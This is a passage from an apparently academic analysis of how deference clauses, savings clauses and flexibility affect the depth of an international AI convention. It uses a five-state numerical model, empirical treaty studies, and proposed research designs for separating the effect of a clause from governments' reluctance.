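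The Convention also gives Parties many protections against risk, even though its duties are of modest depth. Under Article 35, a Party can leave at about three months' notice, which is shorter than usual. Helfer quotes the observation that a treaty with easy withdrawal needs fewer specific protections against risk, yet the Convention also has a federal reservation, a choice over how to address companies, broad exclusions and wording that refers to domestic law. Leaving a human rights treaty is probably embarrassing enough to make the formal exit less useful than it looks, but this explains the need for some further flexibility better than the need for so many kinds.

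Trade agreements provide some support for the insurance theory. In *The politics of trade agreement design*, Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015) find, with qualifications, that deeper trade agreements also tend to be more flexible. This pattern is at least hard to reconcile with the idea that flexible clauses generally make treaties shallow. But the evidence may not apply to an AI treaty that makes the commitment itself imprecise, because a trade agreement typically lets a government suspend a precise commitment, such as a tariff limit.

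*The Breakdown of International Treaties* (Nzelibe 2018) argues that treaties which pass with little domestic opposition are fragile, because they lack an interest group that fought for them and will defend them later. Rich countries accepted investment treaties readily, since their own laws already forbade taking property without compensation. Problems began when tribunals interpreted the treaties as requiring more than domestic law did. World trade rules, which governments adopted after bitter domestic fights, have survived unfavourable rulings better.

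The Convention has no tribunal that could surprise its Parties in this way, so it may avoid the shock that damaged investment treaties. It could still lack defenders, because when a government meets a duty with existing law, companies have little reason to oppose the duty and the public has little reason to notice if the government stops complying.

### A model with five states

A small example can show when deference lowers total protection and when it raises it. Suppose five states regulate AI in hiring at levels 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, where a higher number means more protection. Each would accept up to 2 points more if a treaty bound the others as well, so their limits are 4, 6, 7, 9 and 11. The treaty sets one minimum, and any state may exceed it.

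If all five states must agree, the minimum cannot be higher than 4, because the least willing state will accept no more than that. That state rises from 2 to 4 and the other four already comply, so the treaty adds 2 points in total.

Now suppose a state can meet the duty by maintaining whatever law it has. No state then has to change its law, so the gain is 0.

Suppose instead that the treaty exempts the lowest state and the other four still agree. They can accept a minimum of 6, which raises one state from 4 to 6 and another from 5 to 6, for a total gain of 3. In this case, the exemption produces a stronger treaty than unanimity does.

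| Design | Minimum | States that raise their level | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must accept one minimum | 4 | 2 → 4 | 2 |
| Existing law is always enough | None in effect | None | 0 |
| Lowest state exempt, others not deterred | 6 | 4 → 6, 5 → 6 | 3 |
| Lowest state exempt, others accept only 1 point more | 5 | 4 → 5 | 1 |
| Each state accepts its own binding target | Varies | All five, by 2 each | 10 |

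The result for the exemption depends above all on the assumption that the exempt state's freedom does not make the other four less willing to accept obligations. If they fear losing companies to the exempt state, they may accept less. If each will add only 1 point, the minimum falls to 5 and the gain to 1, which is worse than having no exemption. The two designs do equally well when each of the four will add 1.5 points, so the exemption is better only if they keep more than three-quarters of their original willingness.

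This kind of competition seems more likely for rules on developing AI models than for rules on using them. A company can train a model in the exempt state and sell it elsewhere, but a hospital cannot easily move its patients abroad to avoid a documentation rule.

The example also assumes that only the lowest state can use the exemption. If any state may use it after the others have settled on a minimum of 6, the state at level 4 could take it too, which would reduce the gain to 1. If the state at 5 also took it, the gain would be 0. The Convention likewise gives every Party its choice over companies.

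Exempting more states also doesn't always improve the treaty. If negotiators exempted the two lowest states from the start, the remaining three could accept a minimum of 7. Only the state at level 5 would have to raise its level, and the gain would fall back to 2. The best number of exemptions depends on how the states' levels are spread out, which negotiators may not know if governments hide their true limits.

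Separate binding targets add 10 points, much more than any common minimum. This is the arithmetic behind Gilligan's argument. But separate targets work only if each state reveals how far it would go and the others believe it will keep its promise.

The zero in the row for existing law covers only the most extreme domestic-law wording, where a reference lets domestic law determine how much protection the article requires and no outside standard applies. The phrase "adopt or maintain measures" does not go that far, as the Swiss analysis of Article 16 showed.

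The point totals don't show who gains protection. Under unanimity, the whole gain goes to people in the state at level 2, who have the least protection. Under the exemption, they gain nothing, and people in the two middle states gain instead. In a human rights treaty, there is some reason to give priority to the people with the weakest protection, even if an economist might prefer the larger total.

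The example also assumes that states with stricter laws keep them. A minimum-standard clause would not stop the states at 7 and 9 from treating the new minimum of 6 as sufficient and relaxing their laws to match. If they did, they would remove 4 points, more than the treaty had added.

### What surveys of treaties have found

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They checked each text for certain features and counted how many states had ratified it by 2006. Their statistical model adjusts for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open to ratification.

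| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified targets | 30% fewer | Yes |
| Monitoring | 6% more | No |
| Enforcement | 6% more | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more | Yes |
| Help for all members | 79% more | Yes |
| Help for developing countries | 648% more | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer | Yes |

Precise targets thus appear to reduce participation, but other features can offset this. The Montreal Protocol has quantified targets, monitoring and enforcement, yet the model predicts 145 ratifications because the Protocol also helps developing countries comply. The actual number was 164. This evidence suggests that negotiators who want more members can help pay for compliance instead of weakening the duties.

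The Convention is designed rather differently, with no quantified targets, which should help participation, but also no fund to help poorer Parties. It leaves Parties to settle disputes themselves, which seems to do little to attract members. When Bernauer and colleagues compared types of dispute procedure in environmental treaties, sending disputes to an outside body such as the International Court of Justice was associated with significantly more ratifications. Asking members to find their own solution had no clear effect. This casts some doubt on whether removing the Court and arbitration from the Convention's drafts made it easier to join. Human rights treaties may differ from environmental ones in this respect, however, because governments that join them can expect closer scrutiny of how they treat their own people.

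The finding on enforcement is also less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers recorded only whether a treaty had an enforcement procedure, not how strong it was. They acknowledge that most of these procedures may be too weak to deter anyone. If so, governments would have no reason to avoid a treaty over penalties they never expected to face.

None of the features in the study is a conflict clause, so its results bear on whether demanding duties drive states away, but not on what a savings clause does to the duties around it. *Managing Institutional Complexity* (Oberthür and Stokke, 2011) includes a chapter by Mark Axelrod on savings clauses and the "chilling effect", in which negotiators avoid ambitious rules because an existing agreement already covers part of the subject. This effect would be difficult to find by reading treaties, since rules that negotiators never proposed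 do not appear in the text.

Institutions can also defer to one another without any treaty clause. Tyler Pratt's 2018 study of international organisations used more than 2,000 policy documents on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. He found that organisations that deferred to one another were more likely to concentrate on separate parts of a problem. Power also influenced who deferred to whom, so efficiency alone does not explain the resulting division of labour.

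In a related case, the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, clarified the existing division of work among institutions without changing it. Oberthür and Pożarowska (2013), in *Managing Institutional Complexity and Fragmentation*, attribute this to the strength of the governments that favoured the status quo. They add that even this kind of consolidation can lead to important new developments.

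Both findings suggest a benefit of deference that the five-state example leaves out. By borrowing the OECD's definition of an AI system, the Convention's negotiators spared companies and regulators a second definition without lowering any duty. Deference on such a technical point is much easier to defend than deference on whether a person gets a remedy, but the studies do not suggest that governments will limit deference to technical points.

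### Why cause is hard to establish

A reluctant government tends to ask for both weak duties and deferential clauses, so the two would appear together even if neither caused the other. Finding weaker duties in treaties with savings clauses, even across a large sample, would therefore not show that the clauses had weakened the duties.

A hypothetical sample of 100 treaties shows how misleading this can be. Willing governments negotiated half of them and wrote duties with an average depth of 6. Reluctant governments negotiated the rest, where the average depth is 2. A savings clause makes no difference to depth in either group.

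| Negotiators | Treaties with a savings clause | Treaties without one | Average depth, with or without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing governments | 10 | 40 | 6 |
| Reluctant governments | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Average depth of all treaties in the column | 2.8 | 5.2 | |

Treaties with the clause have an average depth of 2.8, compared with 5.2 for treaties without it. The clause has no effect on depth by construction, so the apparent reduction of almost half comes entirely from who uses it.

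A simple comparison can also err in the opposite direction. If governments seek flexible clauses as insurance mainly when a treaty is demanding, those clauses will appear in the deepest treaties. Flexibility would then seem to deepen cooperation, even if each clause reduced what its treaty achieved. The correlation that Baccini and colleagues report in trade agreements could reflect either this selection or a real effect of flexibility.

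There is good evidence that governments choose such clauses to suit their partners. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded the exit provisions of 2,536 investment treaties and interviewed negotiators. Some of the treaties allow either side to leave at any time, while others bind both for decades. Democracies that exported capital secured longer commitments with less democratic partners, but the pattern did not appear when the exporter was an autocracy. Comparing treaties with long and short commitments therefore also means comparing different kinds of partners.

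Studies of completed treaties also leave out failed negotiations. This matters if a savings clause rescues a text that would have collapsed, as one may have done for the Cartagena Protocol, because the resulting treaty should then be compared with having no agreement. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Negotiators may have weakened their texts beforehand to attract members, so the study probably underestimates how much specific duties deter states from joining.

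They do have a partial answer. If every treaty only recorded what all governments already wanted, the number of ratifications should vary little between treaties, but in their sample it ranged from 1 to 180. This is a good argument against the extreme view that treaties never require anything of anyone. It doesn't rule out a milder version, in which negotiators try to write a text that everyone can accept but misjudge what their parliaments will approve.

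Depth is hard to measure. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, distinguishes what a treaty's text is meant to achieve from how much its members cooperate. A deferential clause could weaken the text without reducing cooperation, for example if governments would never have used the stronger wording against one another. It could also leave the text looking strong while giving governments an excuse not to apply it.

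### Comparisons that could separate the two

Researchers cannot assign clauses to treaties at random, but they can come closer to a fair test by finding a case where the clause changes while the governments' willingness to act stays the same.

Successive drafts of one treaty are a natural place to look for evidence on whether deference lowers obligations, because the subject and most of the negotiators stay the same. In the AI Convention's drafts, references to domestic law preceded the loss of human review. But several provisions often changed at once between drafts, and governments' positions are confidential, so the drafts cannot show what would have happened if only one clause had changed.

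Clauses that drafters copy from a template, such as the disconnection clause in the AI Convention's first draft, offer a better comparison. A clause that a secretariat includes by habit is weaker evidence of a government's reluctance than one a delegation fought for. If treaties with copied clauses were as deep as similar treaties without them, while treaties with hard-fought clauses were shallower, reluctance would be a more likely cause than the clauses themselves.

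A ruling can change how much protection a clause gives governments after they have signed it. In *Eco Oro*, an environmental exception did not spare Colombia from liability, so other governments with similar exceptions in their investment treaties had reason to feel less protected. A researcher could count the new environmental rules these governments adopted before and after the ruling, and compare the change with that among governments whose treaties had no such exception. If a difference appeared only after the ruling, the governments' reluctance when they signed would not explain it.

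Researchers can also compare duties within one treaty. Article 14(1) of the Convention limits remedies to those that other international obligations require, while Article 14(2) requires records and complaint procedures without that limit. If governments that accepted both later passed laws to carry out only the second, the wording would be a plausible reason. But negotiators may also have put the limit on remedies because governments were least willing to act there.

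The choice over private companies could provide the clearest evidence, because some Parties will apply the Convention's principles to companies and others will not. Researchers could record each government's existing law and published plans before it makes its declaration, then compare governments that had planned similar rules but declared differently. This would be better than comparing Norway with Ukraine after a few years, because those two differ in wealth, in their relationship with the EU and in much else. If governments that chose "other appropriate measures" went on to drop rules they had already announced, the clause would be a likely cause. Most signatories have not yet declared, so researchers still have time to record their plans.
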